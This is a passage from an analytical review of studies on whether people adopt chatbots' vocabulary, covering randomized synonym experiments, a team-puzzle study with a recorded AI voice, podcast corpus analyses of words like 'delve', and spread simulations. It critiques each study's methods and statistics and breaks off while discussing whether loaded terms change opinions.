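A chatbot can adopt users' words more often than they adopt its words and still draw users towards a shared vocabulary. For example, 1,000 people might each have their own name for an object that a chatbot calls a "mug". Suppose the chatbot adopts the user's name in 400 of the conversations, and 100 users adopt "mug". The chatbot has switched four times as often, but to hundreds of different names, and it will start the next conversation with "mug" again. The 100 users have all switched to the same word. An average score per turn would show that the chatbot switches more often, but not that the users converge on one word.

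Converging on someone's language can be a way of influencing them. The waitresses who repeated their customers' orders got larger tips, and a lawyer who echoes a justice may do so to win the case. So a model that converges on its user may not be the weaker partner, even though Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues predicted that people with less power converge more. Blevins and colleagues did not measure trust, but they worry that people will trust a model more if it converges as a person would, even when it is unreliable. If they are right, a model that adopts its users' words could gain more influence over their decisions while having little effect on their vocabulary.

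The logs also don't show what users would have written if the model had used another word. To find that out, researchers would have to vary the model's word at random.

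## Words that people keep after the conversation ends

Yakura and colleagues randomly varied a chatbot's words and then took the chatbot away. This tests persistence, the continued use of a term after the conversation in which the speaker adopted it. A related effect is spillover, the use of a model's terms when talking to other people.

Persistence and spillover can occur separately. A user who says "mug" whenever she opens the chatbot but "cup" to everyone else shows persistence without spillover. If she asks a colleague for a "mug" while the chat is still open, that is spillover, but it doesn't show how long she will keep using the word.

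Words that people keep using after a conversation ends are better evidence of influence than words they copy during it, because the words no longer help them communicate with the model. If a user still says "mug" to a colleague who has always said "cup", she may have come to prefer the word, or it may be easy to recall because she has just been reading it. Ease of recall should fade sooner than a preference, so it matters how long researchers wait before they test.

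### Robots as conversation partners

Researchers first studied this with robots. In *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots*, Beckner, Racz and colleagues (2016) had people form English past tenses in a group. Participants conformed to human peers but not to robots. Brandstetter, a member of that team, suggests in the thesis *The Power of Robot Groups* that participants did not feel part of the robots' group.

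In Brandstetter's next experiment, people and a robot worked together in a group. Participants kept using the robot's words after the interaction, when no robot was in the room. When the robot chose synonyms with positive or negative connotations, the words also affected participants' attitudes to the objects.

In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) cite Brandstetter's work as a case where people converged more with human partners than with machines. They also warn that tasks that require naming things may overstate the effect, because people can avoid naming them in ordinary conversation.

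### The chatbot that never said "cup"

Yakura and colleagues recruited 500 people online in April 2026 and excluded four who reported colour vision deficiency. They used 18 pairs of synonyms, six each of nouns, verbs and adjectives, such as "cup" and "mug", "to fix" and "to repair", and "shiny" and "glossy". Each participant encountered nine of the pairs, and the chatbot used one randomly chosen word from each pair.

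The experiment began with a guessing game. Participants saw six pictures, while GPT-4o saw only one of them, the target. Participants chatted with GPT-4o by text to work out which picture was the target, then learned the answer and described the target aloud. Each of the nine words came up in four of the 12 rounds.

The chatbot had hidden instructions never to repeat a participant's synonym. If a participant asked whether someone in the picture was fixing a lamp, the chatbot had to answer that someone was repairing it. Brennan would call this an embedded correction, and participants could encounter it round after round.

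After the game, participants spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles. Then, without the chatbot, they described three new pictures aloud for an imagined future player. The three pictures together showed one example of each of the nine things. Finally, participants saw nine more pictures and chose which of the two words they preferred for each.

| | Chatbot's word | The other word |
|---|---|---|
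| Descriptions during the game | 61% | 17% |
| Descriptions of new pictures after the puzzles | 58% | 23% |
| Choice between the two words | 63% | 37% |

The first two rows do not add up to 100 because participants could use both words or neither. The difference between the words was 44 percentage points during the game and about 36 after the puzzles, so most of the effect remained. Chance decided which word each participant encountered, so differences in people's earlier habits cannot explain the effect, and it counts as influence in the minimal sense.

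Yakura and colleagues describe the result as a 36-point increase in the use of the chatbot's words. But they compared people whose chatbot said "mug" with people whose chatbot said "cup", and had no group whose chatbot avoided both words. If hearing either word influences people about equally, the chatbot shifted their word use roughly 18 points from what it would otherwise have been. The final choice is easier to interpret. Without any influence, participants would have picked the chatbot's word about half the time, since each word was the chatbot's for about half of them. They picked it 63 percent of the time, a net change of 13 percentage points.

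The effect was weaker when participants could see both words. Of the new descriptions that used exactly one of the two words, about 72 percent used the chatbot's, compared with 63 percent in the final choice. Perhaps some participants did not think of "cup" while speaking but preferred it once they saw it. If so, part of the persistence reflected recall rather than a new preference. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only one possible explanation.

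### What the three-minute test leaves open

Before the final choice, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language. Only 15 of the 496 (3 percent) mentioned a particular pair of words or said that the chatbot had replaced theirs. Yakura and colleagues take this as a sign that the shift was "implicit rather than deliberate". But the question was about the chatbot's language, not the participants' own. Someone could choose "mug" on purpose because the chatbot had just said it, without noticing that the chatbot never said "cup".

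Three minutes is also a short time on which to base a claim about what Yakura and colleagues call "entrenchment in the active vocabulary". By the end of the game, a participant who had switched to "mug" might have said it aloud four times as well as reading it. Priming from this repetition could last for a few puzzles and still be gone the next day. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that a single session captures only an early signal. Testing the same people again a week later would show how much of the effect remained.

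The new description task also closely resembled the game. Participants were still on the same website, describing similar cartoons for someone who would play the same game, and some may have treated "mug" as part of the game's vocabulary. Unlike the newcomers in Brennan and Clark's experiment, the imagined player could not react. The result is therefore better evidence of persistence than of spillover.

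Yakura and colleagues chose familiar synonyms with no strong difference in formality. A user who takes up "repair" without noticing might still refuse "death tax". Loaded terms might also attract people who already agree with what they imply. The 58 percent is therefore a poor guide to how often people would keep a political term.

The chatbot was also unusual in how consistently it kept its own words. In the ChatGPT logs that Blevins studied, models often repeated their users' nouns, so an ordinary chatbot may well say "cup" to a user who types "cup". The experiment shows what can happen when a model doesn't adopt the user's word, but not how often users encounter such a model.

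The experiment had no condition with a human partner. Yakura and colleagues call the effect comparable in size to those in studies of human dialogue, but those studies used different tasks and words. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people keep a chatbot's words longer than another person's. Yakura and colleagues don't need that comparison to claim that chatbots influence vocabulary, but anyone claiming that chatbots differ from people in this respect would.

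*What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) compares AI and human partners, but only on words that second-language learners took up during spoken conversations. The AI introduced about 80 new words on average and human partners about 36. Learners adopted 9.3 percent of the AI's words and 16.2 percent of the human partners'. After the researchers controlled for the number of new words and how much the learners spoke, the kind of partner made no reliable difference.

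In second conversations, however, learners talking to the AI adopted 4.6 new words on average, while those talking to a person adopted 2.6. Learners talking to the AI also adopted more words in first conversations, but that difference was not reliable. An AI may therefore pass on more words just by using more of them, even if learners are no more likely to adopt each one.

### From a chatbot to a face-to-face interview

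Riedl and colleagues tested spillover with a real listener. They asked 97 people, mostly students, to answer five customer complaints using ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. One complaint was about films that kept buffering. ChatGPT had hidden instructions to be warm and empathic with some participants, and to be formal and follow company policy with the others. It opened each exchange with a draft reply and two suggested refinements, and participants could then ask for any changes.

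Each participant then spoke for about five minutes with an experimenter who did not know which version of ChatGPT they had used. The experimenter asked about the task, such as what approach a customer service team should agree on, and not about the AI. Participants therefore had a new listener and a new setting, and they were speaking instead of typing.

Counting the words that participants shared with ChatGPT would not be enough. Anyone who has just spent time on complaints will say "issue" and "response", whatever ChatGPT wrote. Riedl and colleagues therefore use a swapped-exposure baseline. They count how many words in each utterance also appeared in the participant's own exchange with ChatGPT. They then count again using the words that a randomly chosen participant had seen from the other version:

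*spillover = overlap with own exposure − overlap with swapped exposure*

Suppose someone who used the empathic version tells the interviewer, "I'd say sorry and let them know we're looking into the issue." Her own exchange contained "sorry", "let", "know" and "issue", so the overlap is 4. The swapped exchange, from the formal version, contained all of these except "sorry", so the overlap is 3. The spillover is 1, and the words that anyone might use about a complaint cancel out. (The utterance is invented, but "sorry" did appear in 35 participants' exchanges with the empathic version and only 3 with the formal one. For "regarding", the counts were 3 and 32.)

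On average, an utterance shared 3.00 words with the participant's own exchange and 2.79 with a swapped one. Riedl and colleagues repeated the swap 2,000 times, and the average overlap with swapped exchanges reached 3.00 in about 2 percent of the repetitions. The result was nearly the same when they left out utterances that mentioned the AI.

The difference is small. A regression that adjusts for utterance length and differences between speakers estimates the increase at 16 percent. Riedl and colleagues say that this corresponds to "roughly one additional word" in a typical 20-word utterance, but the averages imply a smaller increase. The difference between 3.00 and 2.79 is 0.21 words, or about one extra word in every five utterances, and even 16 percent of 2.79 is less than half a word. A 16 percent increase amounts to a whole word only if the utterance already shares about six words with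 the swapped exchange, more than twice the average.

Part of the 0.21 may not be spillover either. Participants typed about one request per complaint, and ChatGPT's replies depended on what they typed. Someone who often says "refund" might ask ChatGPT to offer a refund, read the word in the reply, and say it again in the interview. A swapped exchange comes from another person's chat and may not contain the word. Her interview would then overlap more with her own exchange than with the swapped one, even though she adopted nothing from ChatGPT.

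A stricter test would replace both sets of words, comparing each utterance with the exchanges of two other participants, one who had the same version of ChatGPT and one who had the other version. Any reliable difference would have to come from the version, which Riedl and colleagues assigned at random.

It is also unclear whether participants took up ChatGPT's words or its advice. Unlike "mug" and "cup", "sorry" and "regarding" are not alternative names for the same thing. The empathic version showed participants how to deal with a complaint, and the interviewer then asked how a team should deal with complaints. A participant who recommends saying sorry first may have learned this from ChatGPT and needed the word to explain it. Riedl and colleagues meant their measure to capture both language and ways of thinking about the task. Taking up ChatGPT's advice would be influence too, but it would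 not be lexical entrainment.

If ChatGPT changed how participants thought about complaints, their written answers might also show it. Riedl and colleagues asked them before and after the task what strategies a customer service team should adopt, then used a language model to compare the meanings of the later answers. Answers from people who had used the same version were not detectably more alike than expected by chance. Riedl and colleagues note that the answers were short and varied a lot between people, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

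### A voice in a team's video call

Their second study looked at words that people use among themselves while an assistant is still present. Twenty teams of three or four, 69 people in all, had 40 minutes on a video call to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests by working out which pattern of gems and symbols produced each curse. An "AI Puzzle Master" gave them a clue every five to seven minutes.

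The assistant was a set of recordings, not a language model, and it could not hear or answer the teams. Half the teams got useful clues, and the others got clues that were misleading or told them nothing new. Within each group, half the teams heard a professional voice actor and half heard a robotic text-to-speech voice, making four conditions of five teams each.

Teams were free to invent names for what they saw. One team might call a curse "swords", while the assistant called it the "duel". For each object, the researchers tracked the share of mentions that used the assistant's term. The share matters because teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just brought up, which would raise a count of its terms even if nobody had switched to them.

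To estimate the assistant's effect, Riedl and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared the change after a clue for the object it mentioned with the change over the same period for objects it did not mention:

*effect = (after − before) for the mentioned object − (after − before) for the other objects*

Suppose the share of "duel" rises from 40 to 60 percent after the duel clue, while the share of the assistant's terms for the other curses rises from 50 to 55 percent. The estimated effect is 20 minus 5, or 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 5 points removes any general drift towards the assistant's vocabulary as a team settles on its terms.

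Across all teams, the effect for the names of the curses was 6 points. Adding up the estimates in the model that separates the four conditions gives these effects:

| | Useful clues | Unhelpful clues |
|---|---|---|
| Human voice | +15 points | +11 points |
| Robotic voice | +6 points | −1 point |

The assistant's names for the curses did not affect teams that had unhelpful clues and the robotic voice. Riedl and colleagues write that this was true of teams with unhelpful clues in general, but with the human voice, unhelpful clues had an estimated effect almost as large as useful ones, and the difference between the two was not reliable. The voice seems to have mattered more than the quality of the clues, although five teams per condition is too few to be confident.

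They also report that teams with unhelpful clues adopted the assistant's "peripheral" terms, and they conclude that teams can resist its words on central matters while unconsciously taking up minor ones. In the regression, use of these terms after a clue rose by about 11 points in teams with unhelpful clues but fell by 16 in teams with useful ones. Their explanation doesn't account for the fall. The category also contains only gems and symbols, and the assistant never mentioned symbols, so the finding depends largely on whether people said "gem" or "diamond".

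One team switched words after a single clue from the assistant. In the first 15 minutes, its members mentioned the gems seven times and always called them "diamonds". The assistant then gave an unhelpful clue that included the word "gems", and the team said "gem" in all eight mentions before the next clue. Later, when some members suspected the clues were misleading, the team alternated between the assistant's word, "duel", and its own, "sword".

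Another team kept its own names even though it trusted its assistant, which gave useful clues in a robotic voice. After a clue about the "quadruple bypass" curse, one member explained that this was what they had been calling "heartbreak", and the team went on saying "heartbreak" or "heart". It also kept "pirate" for what the assistant called the "eye patch". These names look like conceptual pacts, and the team seems to have translated the assistant's terms into its own.

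The assistant could not hear, which rules out the explanation that people said "gem" to help it understand. They are also unlikely to have wanted its approval, because 77 percent of participants disagreed that it was part of their team. However, teams naturally repeat a clue's wording when they discuss it. A member who asks what the assistant meant by "duel" adds to the count without having adopted the term, and the difference-in-differences comparison does not correct for this. The comparison also can't show whether people kept using the words after the conversation, because the assistant stayed on the call until the end.

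### Whether the teams thought alike

Riedl and colleagues also tested whether the assistant affected the teams' shared mental models, meaning their common understanding of the task. After the puzzle, participants rated six statements, including one about whether their team knew specific strategies for its tasks. The researchers treated lower variation in ratings within a team as a sign that its members shared a model to a greater degree.

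When the clues were useful, agreement was similar with both voices. When the clues were unhelpful, agreement was lower with the human voice and higher with the robotic one. Riedl and colleagues suggest that teams can easily treat an unhelpful robotic voice as an outsider and unite against it, but find this harder when the voice sounds human. Participants' use of pronouns fits this idea. "We" was the most common pronoun in teams with a human voice and useful clues, but it was rare when that voice gave unhelpful ones.

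The statistics behind the finding on mental models are doubtful. Riedl and colleagues report F(3, 65) = 5.5 with p = 0.041, but that F value would give a p-value of about 0.002, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The 65 degrees of freedom also imply that they analysed 69 people separately, even though agreement is a property of a team and there were only 20 teams.

Every team had an assistant, so the study cannot show that an unhelpful human voice "disrupted" an agreement that would otherwise have developed. The ratings also measure whether members agree that their team has strategies, and members could agree on that while having different strategies in mind. Teams with the robotic voice and unhelpful clues adopted the fewest of the assistant's names but agreed with each other the most, so if the ratings do measure shared thinking, adopting an assistant's terms and thinking alike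 are separate effects.

### Passing a word to people who never met the machine

Someone who picks up a word can pass it on to other people. Brandstetter and Bartneck (2017) simulated this spread in *Robots will dominate the use of our language* because few people own robots. In the version described in Brandstetter's thesis, robots affected the language of 95 percent of a population when only 11 percent of people had one, on average.

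Yakura and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 2,000 speakers, each linked to about six others. At the start, one speaker in ten used the favoured word. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker usually copied the word of a random neighbour. The researchers then added a source that always used the favoured word and linked it to between 0.5 and 10 percent of the speakers, as a chatbot might be. The word became more common even among speakers with no link to the source. One person who also always used the word, but had only six links, had much less effect.

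These simulations show why a partner with many listeners could matter more than a persuasive individual. But they assume what the experiments are meant to establish. In Yakura's simulation, speakers copy the source as readily as they copy each other, keep the word until they next copy someone, and use it with everyone they know. The experiment with "mug" and "cup" supports the first two assumptions over a period of three minutes. Only the small difference in the interviews supports the third.

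## Model-preferred words in public speech

If people pick up the words that chatbots use unusually often, those words should become more common in public writing and speech. Researchers have looked for this rise in web pages, scientific papers, conference talks and podcasts. These sources cover far more people than any experiment, but researchers did not randomly assign speakers to use a chatbot, and a recording does not show where a speaker picked up a word.

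### Why writing is a poor guide

People can paste a model's text into a document without adopting its vocabulary themselves. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of the web contains such text. They ran an AI-text detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web taken between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last snapshot, 10 percent of pages showed signs of AI writing or editing, as did 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Pew Research Center, which published the analysis, cautions that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, so the 35 percent figure may not apply to recent pages in general.

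On pages dated after the release, words typical of AI, such as "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", rose from 11.9 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26.0 in early 2026. This increase could have happened without people adopting any of these words. If people's own writing stayed at 11.9 and AI wrote 35 percent of the text, the AI text would need to average about 52 uses per 10,000 words to produce the whole increase, which is plausible for words that models are known to overuse.

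*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that "underscore" was the most frequent model-associated word in the full text of papers. But in the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied, "underscore" became less common after ChatGPT's release, so some words that models put into papers have apparently not entered people's speech.

Speech is better evidence of entrainment than writing because people rarely consult a chatbot while speaking. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared more than 30,000 abstracts with over 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences. Eight words that ChatGPT favours, including "significant" and "crucial", became more common in both, though the increase was smaller in the talks. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that speakers may have used language models to prepare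 their talks or slides. Speakers also tend to repeat phrases from the paper they are presenting, which a model may have helped to write.

Yakura and colleagues found a rise in the use of "delve" in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. The same objection applies to these talks, so the researchers then studied podcasts, in which people often speak without a script.

### Scoring a model's preferences

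To find out which words ChatGPT favours, Yakura and colleagues had three of OpenAI's models edit human-written scientific abstracts. They asked the models to polish the text, improve it or rephrase it more clearly, then compared the edited abstracts with the originals. Since both versions cover the same topic, any difference in vocabulary should come from the model.

They call the result the GPT score. If *p* is the share of abstracts that contain a word, the odds of finding it are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the score is a log-odds ratio:

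*GPT score = ln[odds in edited abstracts ÷ odds in original abstracts]*

Suppose "delve" appears in 2 of 1,000 original abstracts and in 100 of the edited ones. The odds rise from about 0.002 to 0.111, a ratio of about 55, and the word's score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 4.0. A common word that goes from 500 abstracts to 598 also gains 98 abstracts, but its score is only 0.4. The score is therefore high for words that are rare in people's writing and much more common in the model's. It is zero for a word the model uses as often as people do and negative for one it uses less often.

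The numbers are invented, but the real score for "delve" was also above 4, the highest of any word. Yakura and colleagues did not know which models people used most or what people asked for, so they calculated each score 1,000 times with different random weights for the models, requests and sources of abstracts, and took the median.

The score measures how models edit scientific prose, which may differ from how they write in ordinary chats. A podcast host who asks ChatGPT for travel advice may rarely see some of the top-scoring words.

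### Finding unscripted speech

Yakura and colleagues collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from January 2017 to April 2026. They first kept episodes in which at least two speakers took turns several times within ten minutes. This removed monologues but could leave in episodes where two hosts read a script together.

Three people therefore listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded. They listened for hesitations, repetitions, corrections and fillers such as "um", and treated about five of these in 30 seconds as the mark of unscripted speech. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the ratings from the sound alone, with about 90 percent accuracy. This second filter left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours.

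Transcription can also create false trends. In YouTube's transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software. Yakura and colleagues therefore transcribed every episode themselves with the same program. They also had a language model check the meaning of the words that ChatGPT favours most, because a search for "swift" would otherwise include mentions of Taylor Swift.

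The raters and the classifier assessed only the middle of each episode, but an episode counts as containing "delve" if the word occurs anywhere in it. If a host reads out an introduction that ChatGPT wrote ("Today we delve into the science of sleep") and then chats freely for an hour, the episode could pass the filter and add to the count.

### The synthetic control

A rise after November 2022 would mean little if "delve" was becoming more common anyway. Yakura and colleagues therefore estimated how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same course as that of "delve" before the release:

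*control in month t = w₁ × (use of word 1 in month t) + w₂ × (use of word 2 in month t) + …*

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A program chose them so that the mix matched "delve" as closely as possible over the six years before the release. The largest weights went to "arc" (24 percent), "dose" (20), "convey" (16), "trauma" (12) and "Mars" (11).

Yakura and colleagues compared "delve" with words that have little to do with delving. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning because people who take up "delve" may say a word like "explore" less, which would make the gap between the two look too large. They also excluded words that ChatGPT clearly favours or avoids, since ChatGPT could have changed how often people say those too.

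If the control predicts that 1 percent of episodes in a given month will contain "delve", and 1.44 percent do, "delve" is 44 percent above its control. This gap is an effect of ChatGPT only if "delve" would otherwise have kept moving with its control. That assumption is reasonable for a year or two but becomes less safe with time, because an event such as a Mars landing could raise the control for reasons unrelated to "delve".

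Almost any word will eventually drift from its control, so Yakura and colleagues ran two kinds of placebo test. In one, they built a control for each of 100 comparison words, as they had for "delve". For each word, they then calculated the ratio of its drift from the control after the release to its drift before. "Delve" had a higher ratio than all 100 comparison words. An ordinary word would have a 1 in 101 chance of ranking first, which gives p = 0.010.

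The other test used false release dates. Yakura and colleagues took the 36 words in the top 1 percent of GPT scores and checked whether their use sped up relative to their controls after each of 28 dates before ChatGPT existed. On average, it did not. Their use did speed up after the real release, but it sped up even more after September 2023. People could have taken up the words gradually, but the later date also means that the test does not tie the change closely to the launch.

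### Which words rose, and where

Yakura and colleagues measured the use of "delve" relative to its control in two periods. The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after the release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
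| Mixed sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The rise is clear only in science and technology, where the researchers expected it to be strongest. Education and business also showed rises, but these are uncertain. In the mixed sample, which comes closest to podcasts in general, the rise was small and could easily be due to chance. People who talk about science and technology in public may use chatbots more than most people do, and they also read more of the papers and articles in which "delve" was spreading.

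"Delve" is only one word, and people noticed it because it was extreme. Yakura and colleagues therefore examined 3,535 words in the science and technology podcasts. For each one, they fitted a line to the gap between the word and its control and allowed the line to bend at the release:

*gap = starting level + earlier slope × time + change in slope × time since release*

Among the 36 words in the top 1 percent, the trend bent upwards for 28 and downwards for 8. The 95 percent interval for the change excluded zero for 13 of the 28, including "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous", and for 2 of the 8. The direction of the change is uncertain for the other 21 words.

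The average change in slope for the 36 words was 0.030, on a scale where 1 means a tenfold increase per year. An average word would therefore be about 11 percent more common after 18 months than its earlier trend implied, much less than the 44 percent for "delve". Yakura and colleagues also report that the median word peaked about 50 percent above its control, but this figure uses each word's highest point.

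The pattern across the vocabulary is better evidence than the size of the change. The average change fell as more words were included, to 0.025 for the top 2 percent by GPT score, 0.015 for the top 5 percent and 0.004 for all words. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the words, the average for the top 1 percent rarely exceeded 0.013. Leaving out "delve" made little difference. But the words ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer, so people do not seem to have adopted its whole style.

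### A smaller study

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) also studied conversational podcasts about science and technology. They chose 17 popular shows, took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022, and counted 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI. The 1,326 episodes contained 22.1 million words.

Anderson and colleagues found that use of the 20 words rose by about 23 percent on a weighted average, while use of 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve", showed no reliable overall change. Fourteen of the 20 words rose and six fell. The rises were statistically significant for "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant", as were the falls for "crucial" and "realm". They describe the increase as moderate and selective.

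Anderson and colleagues found that "delve" went from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million words, a rise of 47 percent that was not significant. The rise amounts to about 20 extra uses in 663 episodes, which is too little speech to be sure about such a rare word. The estimate is almost the same as the 44 percent in the podcast study by Yakura and colleagues, so the result does not contradict that study.

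The two studies disagree about other words. "Crucial" rose credibly in the larger study but fell by 25 percent in the smaller one. "Groundbreaking" also rose in the larger study, while Anderson and colleagues found a fall of 41 percent that was not significant. Anderson and colleagues counted how often speakers used a word, whereas Yakura and colleagues counted episodes that contained it, so one guest who repeats a word can affect the smaller study's results more. *Lex Fridman* also contributed 21 percent of the smaller study's words before 2022 and 31 percent afterwards, because its episodes became longer. Some of the apparent changes may therefore just reflect who appears on that show.

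Anderson and colleagues compare two periods but do not estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. They write that they "cannot definitively attribute the changes to LLM influence". To establish a cause, they suggest following the same speakers for years and recording how much AI text they see, how they use AI and how their vocabulary changes.

### What else could have raised these words

Anderson and colleagues point out that many of the words models overuse were already becoming more common. Models may have learned this trend and then amplified it. The synthetic control accounts for a steady earlier trend, and the tests with false dates make it less likely that the words' rise was already accelerating. A few words could still have risen sharply by chance in late 2022, but it would be a strange coincidence if the words ChatGPT overuses most had also risen the most.

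Changes of topic are harder to rule out. In the science and technology podcasts, "pandemic" and "vaccine" became rarer after ChatGPT's release, while "python" and "gpu" became more common. A shift in what people were discussing could explain both trends without any influence from chatbots. Yakura and colleagues use the GPT score to separate such shifts from ChatGPT's influence, since the score is unremarkable for words like "python".

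This works less well for words that suit conversations about AI. ChatGPT's release also set off a boom in AI news, and a host who discusses a new model may call it "innovative" or "groundbreaking", or say that it "surpassed" an older one, without ever using a chatbot. This effect would begin at the same time as any influence from chatbots, and both would be strongest in technology podcasts. Anderson and colleagues suspect something similar for "align", since people were talking more about aligning AI with human values. "Meticulous" and "delve" are harder to explain this way.

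People may also have said "delve" when talking about the word itself. The period with the 44 percent rise ran from December 2023 to May 2024, and in March and April 2024 researchers drew attention to the words ChatGPT overuses. A host who jokes about ChatGPT overusing "delve" also says the word, so such jokes could have added to the figure for "delve", though they cannot explain why "boast" rose.

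Prepared speech could affect the results even in podcasts that are mostly spontaneous. Anderson and colleagues could not remove all the advertisements and prepared questions from their episodes, though they think these make up only a small part. But when a word occurs only about four times in a million, a few advertisements written with ChatGPT could account for much of an increase of 20 uses.

Finally, people copy one another's words. A guest may say "delve" because a colleague says it, or because she read it in an article that a model helped to write. If she would not have picked up the word without the model, the model still influenced her, but she may have entrained to the colleague rather than the chatbot.

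The podcast data do not record whether a speaker had used ChatGPT. Yakura's experiment with "mug" and "cup" makes direct adoption plausible, but it does not show how much direct adoption contributed to the rise of model-preferred words in podcasts.

Language models have probably had some influence on how people speak on science and technology podcasts, since the link between words' GPT scores and their later use is hard to explain otherwise. But it is unknown how much chatbot conversations contribute, or how large any effect is on people who do not talk about technology for a living.

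### The fall of "delve"

The gap between "delve" and its control peaked around mid-2024 and then closed. Speakers may have begun to avoid the word once they associated it with AI, or they may have encountered it less as newer models stopped using it.

Newer models use "delve" less. Editing by GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the odds that a scientific abstract contained the word about 380-fold, compared with about 100-fold for GPT-4 Turbo and 40-fold for GPT-4o. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used it less than people did. *Beyond Via* (2026) also reports that newer models have abandoned "delve" and "intricate". But the fall in speech began around the time GPT-4o became available for free, when ChatGPT still strongly favoured "delve". Lower exposure may have contributed to the fall, but it does not easily explain why the fall began so soon.

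Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, offer evidence from the abstracts of papers posted online that writers avoid words associated with ChatGPT. Use of "delve" and "intricate" began to fall in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly identified several such words and a month before OpenAI released GPT-4o. Use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. Geng and Trotta suggest that the word is too common to arouse suspicion and that fewer people knew of its link to AI.

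But authors can delete "delve" from a model's draft, so the abstracts do not show that anyone stopped saying it. In speech, the best sign of avoidance would be a fall below the control. If people just forgot a word they had picked up from ChatGPT, their use of it should return to its old level. A lower level would suggest that people who said "delve" before ChatGPT existed were giving it up.

Yakura and colleagues report such a fall, but the evidence is weak. In science and technology, "delve" was 15 percent below its control in the latest six months, and the confidence interval is consistent with no change. The fall is clearer in the mixed sample, at 35 percent, but "delve" had never reliably risen there. Perhaps more people learned of its reputation as an AI word than began using it. The control may also have become inaccurate by 2026, since it relies on a match made before 2023.

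Some people try to resist adopting chatbots' phrasing. Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026) describes an investor in Stockholm who told colleagues that a meeting was not just a morning catch-up but a reset, then recognised the phrasing as a chatbot's. A company founder in San Francisco keeps a tally of colleagues' AI-sounding phrases on an office whiteboard, as a kind of swear jar. These are anecdotes from people who work with technology, but they show that speakers can notice the habit and object to it.

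However, people can only resist words they notice. In the podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more frequent than their controls while use of "delve" fell, and none of the three became as notorious as "delve". Few participants in the "mug" experiment noticed the chatbot's substitutions either. If people notice and resist mainly a few famous words, researchers who track only those words will conclude too early that a model's influence has ended.

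The fall also makes it doubtful that people had adopted "delve" for good. Much of the increase disappeared within about two years, although Yakura and colleagues argue that repeated exposure entrenches a word in a person's vocabulary. The podcasts do not show whether the same people took up the word and later dropped it, because different guests appear over time.

### One source, many listeners

A rise in "delve" was detectable because so many people were using the same model that small changes in their speech added up. For about 18 months after the release, most people used GPT-3.5, which had unusually strong word preferences.

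Yakura's simulation models how far such a preference could spread when one source always uses the favoured word. It is a version of the noisy voter model from physics, in which speakers usually copy a neighbour. With a probability of 0.005, a speaker instead forgets the current word and chooses afresh, with a 10 percent chance of choosing the favoured one. These fresh choices represent the pull of people's old habits. The researchers ran the simulation for 100 rounds without the source and 300 with it, and repeated this 50 times.

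A rough calculation shows what drives the result. When ordinary speakers copy each other, the word moves around but its average share stays about the same. The source pushes the share towards 100 percent, while old habits pull it back towards 10 percent. If *h* is the chance that a random speaker copies the source at a given step, and *r* is the chance of a return to old habits, the share eventually settles near:

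*share = (h × 100% + r × 10%) ÷ (h + r)*

Suppose the source is linked to a tenth of the speakers. Each of them has about six other neighbours, so the source is one of seven that they might copy, and *h* is about 0.1 ÷ 7, or 0.014. With *r* at 0.005, the favoured word reaches a share of about 77 percent. If people returned to their old habits ten times as often, it would reach only about 30 percent. (The calculation ignores who is linked to whom, so the simulation itself will give somewhat different numbers.)

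How far the word spreads therefore depends heavily on how long people keep it, and Yakura and colleagues chose the value of 0.005 rather than estimating it from speech. Their simulation supports the claim that a chatbot with few direct users can change how everyone speaks if people copy it as they copy each other and seldom go back to their old words. It does not add to the evidence that ChatGPT has done so.

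The simulation also leaves out two things that seem to have happened with "delve": speakers avoided the word because it sounded like AI, and the source changed its preference. A more realistic simulation would let speakers drop a word once it became known as a sign of AI, and would replace the source every year or so. The favoured word might then rise and fall, as "delve" did, and another might rise after it.

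Such changes may become harder to detect because people now use models from several companies, and GPT-5 overuses few of the words that made earlier models' text recognizable. A model whose vocabulary is close to ordinary English could still lead millions of people to choose one common word over another, but a score designed to find rare words like "delve" would probably miss that change.

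## Whether adopting a term changes what people think

A podcast host who picks up "delve" from a chatbot probably holds the same opinions as before. "Death tax" is a more consequential word to pick up, because it makes a tax on inheritance sound like a tax on dying. Suppose a chatbot always calls it that, and a user who used to say "estate tax" adopts the new name and turns against the tax. Her change of mind could be related to the term in three ways:

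- **Hearing it changed her mind.** She would have turned against the tax even if she had never said "death tax" herself.
- **Using it changed her mind.** She came to see the tax as she had been describing it.
- **Using it revealed a change.** The chatbot's arguments had already convinced her, and the harsher name then seemed right.

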